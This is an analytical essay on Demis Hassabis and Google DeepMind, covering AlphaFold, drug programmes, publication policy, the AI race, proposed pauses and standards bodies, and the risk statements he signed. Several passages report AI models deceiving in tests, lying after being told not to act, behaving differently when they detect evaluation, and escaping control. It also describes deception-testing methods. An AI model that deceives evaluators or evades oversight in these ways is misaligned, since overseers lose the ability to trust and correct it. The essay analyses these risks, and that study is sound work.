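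Measurement works well for frequent failures but is much harder for rare ones. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a disaster happens less than once in a million uses, they would need about three million clean tests, all representative of real use. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test would make even those results unreliable.

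### AlphaFold

Predicting protein structure was a more ambitious goal in 2016 than it seems now. The Blopig author, who worked on that problem, left the Oxford lecture impressed but doubtful. DeepMind's game-playing programs learned from a score, but the only perfect score for a predicted structure is how closely it matches the real one, which researchers are trying to find.

AlphaFold got round this by learning from structures that biologists had already measured. They had worked out about 150,000 over three or four decades, using expensive equipment such as electron microscopes. During training, AlphaFold predicted known structures, and the training procedure compared each prediction with the right answer. It could then predict the structures of proteins that nobody had measured. According to Hassabis and Manyika, an average protein could in principle take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and AlphaFold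 predicts a plausible one in seconds. Over about a year, DeepMind predicted structures for 200 million proteins, more than a thousand times as many as biologists had measured, and released them in a free database.

Hassabis says AlphaGo and AlphaFold use the same idea, a learned model that narrows down a search. This describes AlphaGo better, because the 2020 version of AlphaFold produces a structure fairly directly and refines it over a few passes, without exploring thousands of alternatives. So the doubter at Oxford had a point about the methods, but Hassabis was right that AI could solve the problem.

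Biologists clearly find AlphaFold useful, though Hassabis probably exaggerates how often they use it. He told Fortune that over three million researchers use it "every day". Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* put the number who had ever used it at more than two million in 2025, so three million is more likely a total than a daily figure.

AlphaFold's Nobel Prize seems to match Hassabis's 2018 forecast that AI would make a discovery of that standard, but unlike the system he had described to Whipple, AlphaFold does not devise hypotheses or design experiments to test them. Biologists had posed the protein-folding question about 50 years earlier, and people at DeepMind chose to work on it.

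In 2015 Hassabis estimated that an AI scientist was ten years or more away. That now looks reasonable, and perhaps a little cautious for mathematics, since AI systems disproved the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures in 2026, work that would have made a mathematician famous. In 2016 he hoped, more modestly, for a research assistant that would take over the drudgery, and this has largely come true. By February 2026 he was using Gemini to help with research, summarise material and write some code.

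### Drugs and the virtual cell

Progress on drugs has been slower. Hassabis told Fortune that it takes ten years on average to go from understanding a disease target to having a drug on the market, and that only about 10% of drugs succeed. Knowing a protein's structure helps with a small part of this process. Isomorphic is therefore building models that predict where a potential drug will bind to a protein and what it will do there. In February 2026 it had about 17 drug programmes and partnerships with the drug companies Eli Lilly and Novartis.

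At an event in Switzerland in 2025, Hassabis said that AI-designed drugs from Isomorphic would be in clinical trials by the end of that year. None had reached human trials by February 2026. Some cancer drugs were then at a very early preclinical stage, and he hoped to start moving towards clinical trials by the end of the year. A year's delay is common in this industry and is weak evidence about whether the approach works.

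A first approved drug wouldn't be much evidence that AI has improved the odds either. If each of the 17 programmes had only the usual 10% chance, and they succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or about 83%. To show an improvement, Isomorphic would need several successes, or a much faster route to the first. Hassabis says that searching for a drug on a computer is hundreds or thousands of times more efficient than searching in a laboratory. Even if he is right, doctors still have to test the drug in patients and wait for the results.

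The virtual cell is further off. Hassabis told Fridman that he had wanted to build one for about 25 years and had been discussing it with the biologist Paul Nurse since the 1990s. Biologists would do most of their experiments on the simulation, perhaps a hundred times faster, and confirm the results in the laboratory. AlphaFold 3, the latest version, predicts how pairs of molecules interact. He next wants to model a whole pathway, a chain of such interactions, and then a yeast cell. Yeast has roughly 6,000 kinds of protein, which gives about 18 million possible pairs, and many processes in a cell involve more than two molecules at once.

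### From "free rein" to a "shipping culture"

Mustafa Suleyman said in 2015 that DeepMind was not expected to raise Google's advertising revenue. A year later Byford asked Hassabis whether Google had told him how DeepMind's work would fit into its products or business model. He said no, because DeepMind had "a pretty free rein" to do what was best for research. Its projects tended to last two to three years and often began without a planned product, while Google Brain worked in cycles of 12 to 18 months. In 2018 Hassabis told Whipple that he preferred science and that running a public company had never appealed to him, because life would be "just earnings calls and quarterly targets".

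Hassabis always had some connection to products. He told Byford that DeepMind was doing a lot of early work on Google products and that smartphone assistants were "very core" to Google's future. By 2018, DeepMind's software was recommending purchases in Google's app store and saving energy in its server rooms.

By July 2025, products were a much larger part of Hassabis's job. He told Fridman that he was cutting away bureaucracy so that the research culture and "the relentless shipping culture" could both flourish. A new version of Gemini took about six months, much less time than DeepMind's old projects. When Fridman told him that the Gemini teams considered him "a great product guy", he credited his years of designing games for millions of players. He said that only products with cutting-edge technology inside would excite him.

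In February 2026 Hassabis told Fortune that Google DeepMind was the "engine room" of Google and that he was very proud of "getting the shipping culture going". He cited Wall Street and the share price as signs that the outside world was noticing DeepMind's momentum. This is striking because he had been so glad to escape quarterly targets, though by 2026 investors were watching his work whether he liked it or not.

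Alphabet's capital expenditure rose from about $10 billion in 2015 to about $52 billion in 2024. Most of this went on computers and data centres, though not all of the spending was for AI. DeepMind's British accounts show revenue of more than $7.8 billion over the five years to the end of 2024, or almost $1.6 billion a year. All of that revenue came from other parts of Alphabet, so it reflects what Google decided to pay, not what customers would have paid. The accounts also show DeepMind spent more than $9.6 billion of Google's capital on operating expenses. The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in autumn 2025 and more than a billion a year later, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

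### What DeepMind publishes

In 2018, Whipple thought it odd that a supposedly money-making company was about to publish the details of AlphaZero, a key part of its intellectual property. Google's researchers had published the transformer just as openly the year before.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had become much more guarded about publishing research. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and quotes a current researcher who couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that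 DeepMind blocked some papers entirely. A former researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, said the company now "cares more about product" and less about publishing results for the public good.

These articles all repeat one newspaper's report, so they add no evidence beyond its seven sources. Google DeepMind told the Financial Times that it was committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. That statement is compatible with a six-month delay.

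A delay is fairly easy to defend because other researchers can still check the work when it comes out. There is also a reason for caution unrelated to profit. Hassabis told Fridman that he had not heard a clear solution for sharing powerful AI with good researchers but not with people who would misuse it.

Selective publication is much harder to defend. Sherwood News reports the scientists' claim that DeepMind held back both work showing Google's models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If this is true, outsiders see a biased sample of the results. The scientific method that Hassabis praises depends on people publishing results they don't like.

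The pressure seems to have affected his favourite project, AlphaFold, too. Hassabis told Fridman that he strongly favours open science and that DeepMind had practised it with "all our science projects like AlphaFold". That is true of the free AlphaFold database, but DeepMind published its AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code. When it released the code that November, it allowed only non-commercial use. Isomorphic, which helped develop AlphaFold 3, uses it to design drugs commercially.

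### Do the products pay for the science?

Hassabis says they do. He told Fortune that AlphaFold had cost a lot of money and that he wanted to give the world more things like it, "but that requires us to be successful also on the commercial side".

This is only partly true of the past. DeepMind solved protein structure prediction in 2020, before Gemini existed. It needed Google's computers and the money Google earned, mainly from advertising, but it didn't need to make products itself. The argument is stronger for the future. People who ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine may see fewer of Google's ads, so Google may need good AI products to protect the income that paid for AlphaFold. Hassabis had this in mind when he told Fortune, "if we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will".

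He has some experience using products to support research. He told Byford that in his games career he had been "trying to sneak in AI research through the back door". By the mid-2000s he felt he had taken this as far as he could, because "publishers just want the game". Google is far richer and more patient than a games publisher, but it also has customers waiting for the next release.

A more cynical view is that Google now uses the science to justify its products to the public. Hassabis comes close to saying this. He told Fridman that projects like AlphaFold were important partly because society needs to see examples of AI's huge benefits, and he told Fortune that he wanted Google to be "a role model" for them.

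But Hassabis was already promising to use AI for science in 2016, when DeepMind had few products to justify, so he can't have first made the promise to justify them. If AlphaFold had been mainly good publicity, Google's executives should also have been happy with it. SynBioBeta's *Demis Hassabis Addresses Speculations Amid Transition at Google DeepMind* cites a Financial Times report that senior executives had grown frustrated with his "lighter focus on commercial demands", in particular his decision to release AlphaFold freely. The article is second-hand and mixes this with investors' rumours, so it deserves little weight, but it suggests that he gave AlphaFold away because he wanted to, and that doing so hurt his standing in the company somewhat.

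The products seem to have changed what DeepMind does and publishes much more than they have changed what Hassabis wants AGI for. It would be easier to judge how much they have displaced the science if Google disclosed what shares of DeepMind's computing power go to Gemini and to projects like AlphaFold. Hassabis readily tells interviewers how he divides resources between scaling and new ideas, but doesn't disclose those shares.

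## Racing: what he said before and after ChatGPT

Well before ChatGPT came out, Hassabis wanted AI developers to cooperate as they approached AGI. Since 2023 he has also helped lead one of the companies competing hardest to build it. His views on racing have changed less than his role has, but in 2024 he described a pause that Google could begin by itself, and in 2026 he described slowdowns that depend on everyone else.

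### Before ChatGPT

In 2015, when Hassabis was putting AGI many decades away, he responded to talk of restraint by retorting, "A moratorium on all AI work?" He evidently thought the idea absurd. But such a moratorium would have covered spam filters and speech recognition, so someone could oppose it and still want to halt work on the most powerful systems once they became dangerous.

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, Hassabis suggested on DeepMind's podcast that when AGI was near, it might be best to pause the push for better performance and analyse the systems in minute detail, perhaps even proving mathematically what they could and couldn't do.

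In DeepMind's early years, Hassabis compared it to the Manhattan Project, in 2015, and to the Apollo programme, including in his 2016 Oxford lecture. In the Manhattan comparison he was describing the quality of DeepMind's staff, not secrecy, weapons or a contest with an enemy. But both projects were races, Apollo against the Soviet Union and the Manhattan Project against a feared German atomic bomb, so the comparisons can easily be read as implying a rival even if Hassabis didn't intend one.

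By January 2017 he was talking about how rivals should behave. He sat on a panel about superintelligence with Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and six others at the Future of Life Institute's conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California. The Trustless Computing Association, an advocacy group, quotes him as saying that the most capable developers should agree on "safety protocols or safety procedures", or perhaps agree to verify their systems. Its quotations contain typing errors, so his exact words are uncertain, but the idea resembles what he proposed in 2026.

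Bostrom instead thought the overall speed of AI progress would be very hard to change, so the best hope was that whoever got there first would have enough of a lead to slow down for a few months. A developer six months ahead can spend up to six months on safety without losing first place.

This argument gives a safety-minded laboratory a respectable reason to hurry. It fit DeepMind's position in 2017, the year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, when Hassabis could reasonably believe he had such a lead. It has fit Google's position less well since then, and by the summer of 2026 Google was behind some of its competitors.

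### "Not moving fast and breaking things"

Time published *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution* on 12 January 2023, six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," Hassabis told the magazine. He was rejecting an old Facebook motto that encouraged engineers to release a product first and fix its problems later. He thought AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and he compared some of the people working on it to experimentalists who don't realise "they're holding dangerous material". The magazine presented the interview as an appeal to his competitors.

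Google moved fast anyway, announcing Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, on 6 February and opening it to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March. The launch publicity included a wrong answer from Bard about the James Webb Space Telescope. In May, a month after taking charge of Google's merged AI division, Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI and said AI products were DeepMind's current priority. The division released the first Gemini models in December.

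Hassabis wasn't running Google's chatbot work in January 2023, so it would be unfair to blame him for Bard. But he was responsible for Gemini, and he released it within a year of asking his competitors to be cautious.

Hassabis had talked about pausing the March before the interview, when ChatGPT had not yet given him a reason to want his competitors to slow down, so he didn't make up his caution for the interview. Self-interest may still have affected when he spoke and how forcefully, since DeepMind had no public chatbot at the time and a general slowdown could have helped it catch up while doing it little harm.

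### When he would pause

In February 2024 Patel asked Hassabis what he would have to see to stop training Gemini 2. Hassabis described a case where developers had explicitly told a system not to do something, but it "did it and it lied about it". "Then you would ideally pause," he said, and find out why before continuing. He hoped any such surprise would happen in a secure simulation. He didn't think the systems of the time were dangerous, but thought later ones might be in a few years.

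This is his most useful statement about pausing, because researchers could observe the trigger and Google could act on it alone. But he said "ideally", which leaves room for Google to keep going because of a launch date or a competitor's new model. He also didn't say how serious the lie would have to be, or how well his researchers would have to understand it before resuming.

The question came up again, less directly, at Davos in January 2026. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, told Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei that models had proved capable of deception over the past year. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis replies that the technical risks are "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". He didn't mention stopping. This doesn't prove that he had dropped the standard he gave Patel, since he may not have had deception in contrived tests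 in mind. But he hasn't yet explained what would meet that standard if the deception of 2025 didn't.

That same week Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause, to give regulation and society time to adjust, if all the other big AI companies were willing. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his answer, which began "I think so". He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards.

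In 2024 Hassabis described a pause that Google could begin after catching its own model in a lie, but in 2026 he described one that developers would have to begin together, which is very hard to arrange. If ten developers had to join, and each was 90% likely to do so independently of the others, all ten would join only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

The writer Robert Wright, quoted in New Savanna, noted that AI safety advocates applauded the answer online. He thought it was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. That is a fair criticism if the answer is taken as a promise, but the opinion was still worth stating, because a chief executive who says publicly that he would support a pause makes it slightly easier for the next one to say so.

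On the panel with Amodei, Hassabis predicted slower progress than Amodei did, and said it might be good to have a "slightly slower pace" than even his own forecast. Amodei agreed that he would prefer Hassabis's timeline. When Minton Beddoes pointed out that Amodei could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar speed, and that an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. He proposed stopping sales of advanced chips to China. That would leave the competition between him and Hassabis, which he was confident they could "work out".

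### A Manhattan Project or a CERN

In July 2025 Hassabis told Fridman that "winning" was the wrong way to look at AGI. He thought a state-led Manhattan Project for AI would be very dangerous and preferred a shared laboratory like CERN.

This need not be a reversal of the 2015 comparison, because he was then talking about how good his staff were, and in 2025 he was talking about a contest between states. He could have still admired the Manhattan Project's physicists while hoping that no government would repeat the project.

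He told Chang that in the shared laboratory, the best minds in the world would take "the final steps" to AGI together, in a rigorous scientific way, and philosophers, social scientists and economists would help decide what people want from the technology. He said this was "always my dream". His remarks at Asilomar and on the 2022 podcast partly support this, since he was already talking about agreements between developers and about slowing down near the end, but they don't show that he always wanted a single international laboratory.

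CERN is an attractive model because countries that distrust each other have run it together for decades. But an AGI laboratory would lack two of CERN's advantages. No company was making billions from the Higgs boson, so none had to give up a lead to join. CERN also publishes its results, whereas an AGI laboratory might have to withhold some from people who would misuse them. It would need a membership like CERN's, with security closer to the Manhattan Project's.

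He knows the politics are unfavourable. He told Chang that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment", and Minton Beddoes told the panel that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are". His preferred forum has become more practical. In 2024 he wanted an international consensus, ideally through a discussion at "the UN level". In June 2026 he called for a standards body that "ideally would be international", according to Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent* (2026). Three weeks later he proposed an American standards body.

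### The pressure inside Google

Five months before Hassabis dismissed talk of winning, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin wrote to DeepMind's Gemini staff that "the final race to AGI is afoot". He said Google had all the ingredients to win but would have to "turbocharge our efforts". The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* contains the full memo. Brin recommended working 60 hours a week, coming to the office every weekday and using simple technical solutions wherever possible. He also complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" (a punt is a refusal to deal with a request).

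Brin's only formal role at the time was his seat on the board. But he and his co-founder Larry Page together held a majority of Alphabet's votes, so the staff could hardly treat the memo as just another opinion.

Racing, as a safety concern, means taking less care or less time in order to build more powerful AI before rivals do. Brin wanted to save time. It is harder to judge whether he also wanted less care, because many filters block harmless questions, and a company can loosen those without skipping a test for whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Still, an engineer who reads that the race is on and that the products have too many safeguards will probably not think it is time to add another.

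In the memo, Brin also wrote that he expected AGI to arrive through a "takeoff" in which AI improves itself, and concluded that "code matters most". Hassabis was pursuing the same thing but was more worried about it. At Davos, he called this "self-improvement loop" something "that we're all working on", and added that such systems carried risks.

He was also a willing competitor. Earlier in the panel discussion where he suggested a slower pace, he spoke with some pride of bringing "intensity and focus" and a start-up mentality back to Google's AI work, and of shipping models "more and more quickly". In June 2026 he told Semafor that the AI market was probably the most "ferociously competitive" in the technology industry's history, and that this was inevitable once people recognized AI's potential.

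Hassabis said in Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* that in the "era of full commercialization" he also had to balance answering users' questions against training the next model, because a computer can't do both at once. By August 2026, Fortune was linking DeepMind's troubles to staff burnout as well as late models. Brin had acknowledged in his memo that some people who work far more than 60 hours a week burn out.

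### The standards body

Hassabis made his most detailed proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay he published in July 2026, three weeks before he gave up the post of chief executive. He wrote that the field was "locked in" an intense commercial and geopolitical race, and that progress was outpacing people's understanding of the technology. The United States should therefore set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision and at the industry's expense. It would work like this:

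1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". The rules can cover any model that reaches them, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer releases it openly. Weaker models are exempt.
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first.
3. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It also looks for deception and attempts to get round safeguards.
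4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the US.

If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". Semafor called this a potential "mandated pause", which is stronger than what he wrote, because a slowdown may be slight and he didn't say whether a lab could refuse to take part.

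Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In June the administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". He wanted the new body running before the end of the year, with a majority-independent board.

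The independent board matters because the industry would pay most of the costs and at first help design the tests. Hassabis also wanted the body to develop its own secret tests later, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Both are sensible precautions against the companies controlling their own regulator, though they would work only if the body could compete with those companies for technical staff.

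A more serious weakness is that the review comes just before release. Hassabis listed "recursively self-improving systems" among the coming dangers, and a developer could use such a system internally for months, even to build its successor, without releasing it. The review also wouldn't slow the race much by itself. Google releases a new version of Gemini about every six months, so a 30-day review would take up a sixth of that time, but its researchers could keep working on the next version. The power to coordinate a slowdown would therefore matter far more than the tests, but Hassabis described it in less detail than any other part of the plan.

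Amodei also wanted binding regulation, but by an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block unsafe models. Hassabis's plan would also keep models that failed a compulsory test off the US market. According to Axios, they differed mainly over who should have that power.

### Nine hours in September

The agreement that Wright had thought so unlikely partly came about within eight months. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a dire warning about AI, and Amodei published a plan for slowing down. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that, within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. Hassabis wrote on X that the details of Amodei's plan needed refining but that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind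 founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated*, reports that Amodei was asking leading companies to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", including offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to this. Such evaluators could watch how a company uses its models internally, which Hassabis's 30-day review would miss. Amodei also wanted democratic governments to help the companies coordinate, and then to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, though he acknowledged that getting China's cooperation would be difficult.

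The endorsements suggest that the calculation above is too pessimistic in treating each developer's decision as independent. When one company spoke up, it became easier for the others to do so. But a company gives up much less by endorsing a slowdown than by slowing down. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to doing it together.

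Hassabis's own endorsement also carried less authority than it would have in January, because he had given up Gemini in August. He could advise Google to slow down, but he no longer ran the teams that would have to do it.

He was still making the case on 1 December. IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026) reports that he backed a statement by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who had warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human instruction. The article attributes to both men nearly identical sentences about human oversight and safety standards that keep up with the technology. It may have mixed up the two posts, so it is safer to credit Hassabis only with agreeing that AI governance is very important.

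### Can a competitor steer the race?

Hassabis's critics say he warns about an AI race while taking part in it. In February 2026, Fortune praised him for "putting fire under" Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Weeks earlier, he had told a Davos audience that AI would be harder to keep safe if developers raced each other.

His reply, that those leading the field can influence its direction, has some force. Officials and rival executives listened to his proposal in 2026 because he ran a leading laboratory. If he had written the same essay as a retired games designer, he would have had trouble getting a meeting with them. If DeepMind had refused to compete after 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic would still have built more powerful models, and Google would probably have found someone else to run Gemini.

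But every leading developer can make the same argument. If four companies each try to stay in front so that they can steer, they will race one another even if all of them would prefer to go slower. Being in front can also attract competitors, and DeepMind's lead helped to produce OpenAI. Musk has said that he helped to found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he distrusted Google's power over AI after it bought DeepMind. OpenAI's ChatGPT later made Google hurry.

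Google's commercial interests explain less of what Hassabis says than one might expect. Google was behind in January 2023 and July 2026, but he also called for restraint in between. He talked to Patel about pausing in February 2024, soon after Gemini's release. He asked for a slower pace again in January 2026, when he thought Google was back at the top of the leaderboards and Minton Beddoes reminded the audience that its chief rival had declared a "code red".

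Google's interests seem to affect what he does about it. In 2022 he thought a pause might be right when AGI was close, and by October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years. By his own reasoning, the time to slow down had come or very nearly come. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its launch date in June 2026, but reporters treated the delay as a setback, not a precaution. It would be better evidence that a leader can steer if Google held back a finished model for safety while its competitors released theirs.

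## The risk statements he signed and the risks he describes in interviews

Hassabis has signed three well-known public statements about AI risk, in 2015, 2017 and 2023. In interviews over the same years, he went from complaining about "unnecessary fearmongering" to warning that AI could bring biological and nuclear dangers within a couple of years. A signed statement is easier to interpret than an interview answer because its text is fixed. But people with very different views signed the same statements, and nobody could enforce them.

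### What he signed

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It calls for more research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". Its strongest word for what might go wrong is "pitfalls". Hassabis was the sixth person to sign. All three DeepMind founders signed it, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk.

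The letter committed Hassabis to very little. It recommends research but doesn't call for anyone to fund it or to delay anything until it is finished. Yann LeCun, who dismisses fears of an AI takeover, signed it, and so did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Hassabis's signature therefore doesn't show where he stood between them.

The 23 principles in Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) go further. They came out of the conference where Hassabis sat on a panel with Musk and Bostrom, and Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists him as a signatory. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is that AI that improves itself should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". The most demanding is probably that catastrophic risks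 must receive planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact".

Expected impact is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. A 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so anyone who accepts the principle can't ignore extinction just because it is unlikely. But the principle gives no method for estimating the probability. A signatory who put it at one in a billion would expect only eight deaths and could comply by doing almost nothing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the principles don't create enforceable rules.

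The third text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability, date or policy. The organisers kept it short so that experts could more easily voice concern about the most severe risks. Hassabis is the third signatory listed, after the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is dated 30 May, four weeks after Hassabis said that human-level AI might be less than a decade away.

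Hassabis later told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that he had thought "long and hard" about signing and would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits. He said he signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk, and he gave LeCun as an example of someone who held that view. This is a later recollection, but it is believable because the reason is modest. He was arguing only that the risk is above zero, not that it is high.

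### What he didn't sign

Two months before the extinction statement, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hassabis refused to sign. He told Mallaby that a pause was no use unless the whole world joined it, including China, and that nobody could have monitored it. He also thought a long moratorium could make things worse, because chips would keep improving and many more people would be able to build powerful AI when it ended. So the condition he set in January 2026 for a pause, that the whole world agree, was probably not new.

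In October 2025 the institute published another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) names two signatories who had also signed the extinction statement with Hassabis. There is no evidence that he signed this one. By his own definitions, he could have supported the ban while continuing to build AGI, since he reserves "superintelligence" for things that no human brain can do. Few people would have noticed the distinction, though. SiliconANGLE, for example, described the statement as a call to suspend work on AGI.

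It is reasonable to suspect that Hassabis signs statements that don't interfere with Google's work. The pause letter would have interrupted work on Gemini just as Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI, while the extinction statement interrupted nothing. But his objections to the pause letter are serious, and refusing to sign it doesn't show that someone considers the risk small. Yudkowsky also refused, because he thought it asked for too little.

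In July 2026, employees of the leading labs asked the US government, in "Pacing the Frontier", to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, among the signatories, but not Hassabis. This is weak evidence that he didn't sign, because 267 of the 1,134 signatures were anonymous when akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list. Signing would hardly have changed his public position, because two weeks earlier he had proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown.

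### Were the signed words stronger?

| When | What he signed | What it asks for | What he said around then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Open letter on research priorities | More research on keeping AI safe and useful | "unnecessary fearmongering"; "Of course we can stop it" |
| 2016 to 2017 | Asilomar principles | Precautions in proportion to expected harm | There were "legitimate risks" |
| 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | The same priority as pandemics and nuclear war | Some AI researchers don't realise "they're holding dangerous material" |

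The 2015 letter and his interviews from that year differ mostly in emphasis. Someone can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want research on it. "Of course we can stop it" is harder to reconcile with the letter, since there would be less need for research on controlling AI if people could obviously switch it off. Perhaps he meant that researchers could stop it because they would have done that research by then.

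The gap was widest after the extinction statement. In February 2024, nine months after signing it, Hassabis told Patel that the systems of the time were "not dangerous, in my opinion", although they might be in a few years. He spoke of "unintended consequences" that could be "quite severe", which is milder language than the statement's warning of human extinction.

The statement differs from his interviews more in vocabulary than in logic. It is about priorities, and someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still want governments to work on preventing it. It also doesn't say that any existing system is dangerous. But its comparison with nuclear war implies extensive government action, since nuclear weapons are subject to treaties, inspections and export controls. Hassabis accepted this in October 2023, and went further than anything he had signed, when he told the Guardian that the world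 could begin with an AI equivalent of the UN's climate science panel and might eventually need an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to audit AI.

### Why he won't give a p(doom)

When Fridman asked for his p(doom) in July 2025, Hassabis said he didn't have one, because a number "would imply a level of precision that is not there". He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", and said that alone was sobering. He said nobody knew how fast the technology would develop or how easy it would be to control, and that some problems might turn out easier than expected and others harder.

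Hassabis has a point that it is hard to put a precise probability on the risk. There are no known past cases of a species building something more intelligent than itself, and the probability also depends on what governments and companies do next. A number from the head of Google DeepMind would have made headlines without the reasons for it.

But in the same conversation he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and roughly even odds that scaling would be enough to get there. There are no past cases to count for those questions either. He knows more about building AI than about how civilisations end, which may justify some of the difference. Still, he could have given a range. "Non-negligible" could mean one in a thousand or one in three, and people who believed those two numbers would want very different policies. In the autumn 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance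 of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. We can't tell whether Hassabis is more or less worried than that.

The missing number matters most for his argument in favour of going ahead. He told Fridman that "the only rational, sensible approach" was to proceed with cautious optimism, because AI could cure diseases and provide abundant energy. Without AI, he said, he would be very worried about how humanity would deal with the climate, ageing and scarce resources. This is a comparison of two risks. If survival were the only concern, building AGI would make sense when

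risk added by AGI < risk removed by AGI

Hassabis doesn't estimate either side of this comparison. Climate change and ageing cause enormous suffering, but they are much less likely than an uncontrolled AI to kill everyone, so on survival alone the comparison may well go against him. He could reply that survival isn't everything and that billions of people would benefit from the cures. That is a respectable position, but the answer then depends on how much extinction risk people should accept for those benefits, which is hard to discuss without numbers. His argument is also a better case for building AGI eventually than for building it quickly, because the cures would still be valuable if they arrived ten years later.

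### Misuse and loss of control

Hassabis divides the dangers into people using AI to do harm and AI systems escaping human control. He told Fridman that the two "operate over different timescales" and are equally important. People can already misuse AI, whereas loss of control becomes more likely as systems act more independently. AI might help counter misuse by giving early warning of a biological or nuclear threat, but only if that AI is reliable. He called this an "interlocking problem".

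Patel asked Hassabis in 2024 what he would do if tests showed that the next model could help an untrained person make a pandemic-class weapon. Hassabis said Google would generally have to fix this before releasing the model. It could remove some of the training data, train the model to refuse, or add other guardrails. He was also thinking about how to stop spies and criminals from stealing a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it without guardrails. He expected that within three to five years he would want "air gaps", meaning computers with no connection to outside networks.

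Hassabis gave Patel a list of technical measures against loss of control. The most important is probably testing for deception. A researcher could forbid a model to do something, give it a reason to do it anyway, then ask what it did and check the answer against a record of its actions. Hassabis called deception a "root node" trait, because an honest system could help people check everything else. As an example, he said he couldn't come up with Garry Kasparov's chess moves, but Kasparov could explain them to him afterwards.

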